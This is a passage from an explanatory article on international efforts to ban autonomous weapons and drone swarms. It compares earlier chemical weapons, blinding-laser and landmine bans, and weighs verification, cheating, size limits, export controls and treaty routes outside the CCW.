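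The most dangerous violations may be the easiest to detect, though only after the attack. If 10,000 drones attacked a city at once while jammers blocked their radio links, it would be hard for the attacker to claim that people had been directing them. Investigators might then be able to prove a violation, which they could not do from one wrecked drone.

### How earlier bans have worked

Weak verification does not necessarily doom a ban. The three bans most often compared with the proposed one have very different records.

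| Ban | In force since | Inspectors | United States, Russia, China, India and Israel | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1997 | Yes | All except Israel, which signed but has not ratified | All declared stocks destroyed; several known violations |
| Blinding lasers | 1998 | No | All five | No confirmed use in war |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1999 | No | None | Tens of millions of mines destroyed; five members have left |

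The chemical weapons ban has the strongest inspections, but members have still broken it, as Syria did when it used sarin. The inspectors' organization also confirmed that attackers used a Novichok nerve agent, a type the Soviet Union had developed, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The target, a former Russian spy, survived, but a local woman died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Months earlier, inspectors had certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but in the convention's first 28 years nobody did, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would look foolish. The ban has achieved a great deal by reducing chemical weapons from a part of national arsenals to an occasional crime, but it has not ended their use.

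The blinding laser ban, a CCW protocol, may have worked best, although nobody checks compliance. When governments agreed to it in 1995, the United States was developing laser weapons that could damage eyes and a Chinese company was advertising one. The Pentagon cancelled an American programme in the same month as the agreement. The ban covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and devices that dazzle temporarily. They gave up little, because blinding a soldier has few advantages over shooting him.

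The landmine treaty did much good without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade has almost ended. But Russia never joined, and its invasion of Ukraine led five of its neighbours to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, saying they might need mines to defend themselves. Ukraine, also a member, accepted American mines in late 2024 and announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot leave until the war is over.

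These cases suggest that whether a ban lasts depends more on the weapon's military value than on inspection. States kept the laser ban because they did not need the weapon, but abandoned the landmine ban when they thought they needed landmines. So a ban on indiscriminate swarms might last, but a ban on drones that keep attacking when the enemy jams them would probably be abandoned like the landmine treaty, or fare worse.

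### Honest states and cheats

The landmine withdrawals support the most common objection to a ban, that honest states would disarm while others cheated. Software makes this problem worse because cheating could be much faster. Secretly rebuilding a chemical arsenal would take months or years, and others might notice. A country with a million piloted drones could have autonomous software ready and install it overnight, and its neighbours might already be losing a war when they found out.

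Supporters can reply that honest states would not be disarmed. They could keep autonomous weapons that attack tanks and radars, develop defences, and hold the drones and most of the software they would need to respond in kind. Leaving the landmine treaty takes only six months in peacetime, and a protocol could have similar terms. This answers much of the objection. But if every army keeps the means to break the ban in a week, the treaty restrains use in peacetime and small wars, and it might collapse in a large one, when mass killing is most likely.

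Another objection is that precise weapons might spare civilians. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that war does. That is possible, since a drone that hits the right truck endangers fewer people nearby than a barrage of shells. But the precision comes from the guidance system, so a person can still approve the strike. The objection is strongest where jamming rules out a human pilot and the army would otherwise use artillery. Even there, total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the death rate per strike. If one civilian died in 10 percent of artillery strikes and 2 percent of autonomous drone strikes, the drones would kill fewer civilians only if the army launched fewer than five times as many strikes.

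Critics also object that nobody can define the weapon, but this objection has been weaker since September 2026, because the experts now have a definition that all of them accepted, although only as a working one. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recorded years of earlier argument over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on it, and most other states wanted it removed. Earlier treaties have worked without settling every definition. Members of the landmine treaty, for example, still disagree about anti-vehicle mines so sensitive that a person can set them off. The wording of the rule itself is a harder problem, because "control and human judgment" could mean an officer studying each target or an officer approving a whole night's attacks in advance.

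### Smaller steps

A size limit would avoid much of the verification problem, because an inspector can weigh a drone without reading its software. States might ban autonomous weapons below, say, 25 kilograms. Killing 100,000 people at the one-in-four success rate used earlier takes 400,000 drones. At 100 grams each, they would weigh 40 tonnes and fit into two large shipping containers carrying up to 26 tonnes each. At 25 kilograms each, they would weigh 10,000 tonnes and fill almost 400 containers. Heavier drones carry more explosive and could kill several people each, so the real difference would be smaller, but a hidden attack would still be much harder to prepare. However, this limit would also ban autonomy in most of the small explosive drones used in Ukraine, which weigh a few kilograms. A limit of a few hundred grams would be easier for armies to accept and would still ban the palm-sized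 drones shown in *Slaughterbots*.

Export controls would require less of the great powers, which would keep their own weapons. Controls on small drones have mostly failed. Controls on the software that coordinates thousands of drones might work better, since fewer companies can write it, but anyone who stole it could copy it for free. Such controls would slow terrorists and poor states but, by design, would leave the most capable weapons with the governments that already had them.

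The narrowest rule would cover only nuclear decisions, and most nuclear states say they already follow it, but none of them backed the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. A general resolution on military AI did better, passing the First Committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A nuclear rule is worth having because few governments would be tempted to break it, but it would not restrict drones.

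### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Canada started such talks on landmines in October 1996, after the CCW had failed to ban them, and governments signed the treaty 14 months later. Norway led similar talks that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs that scatter smaller bombs. When the CCW's previous review conference ended without progress in 2021, the campaign group UNA-UK compared the deadlock to those that had led to the two treaties.

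A treaty could also go through the General Assembly, which can adopt a text without consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. But Russia and India have never joined, and the United States signed it without ratifying it.

Singapore told the September meeting that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. India and South Africa also warned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Their worry is reasonable, because the countries most likely to field swarms would be missing and the CCW process might weaken. Still, a treaty can affect countries that never join it. The United States refused to sign the ban on cluster bombs, but its last manufacturer of them stopped production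 in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The country still had old stocks, however, and sent some to Ukraine in 2023.

If the great powers ignored a ban, the weapons it covered would be in fewer hands, mostly those of the strongest armies. A country that joined would give up a cheap way to threaten a much larger one. If the treaty still let it use autonomous weapons against tanks, ships and incoming drones, it would keep most of its means of defence and lose mainly the ability to massacre people. A ban on all autonomous weapons would leave it close to defenceless against a neighbour who had them. This is a strong reason to prefer the two-part proposal to a total ban, as long as the great powers are likely to stay outside.

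The treaty might also fail to stop governments from using autonomous weapons against their own people. The CCW deals with war, and a 2001 amendment that extended it to civil wars expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A protocol that regulated the use of autonomous weapons only in war could leave a president free to send drones after protesters. The chemical weapons ban has a similar exception, which lets police use tear gas that soldiers may not use in battle. The ICRC's draft would do more, because it forbids states "in all circumstances" to develop autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty from the General Assembly could also cover the police, though the governments most likely to use such weapons on their own people would have the least reason to sign it.
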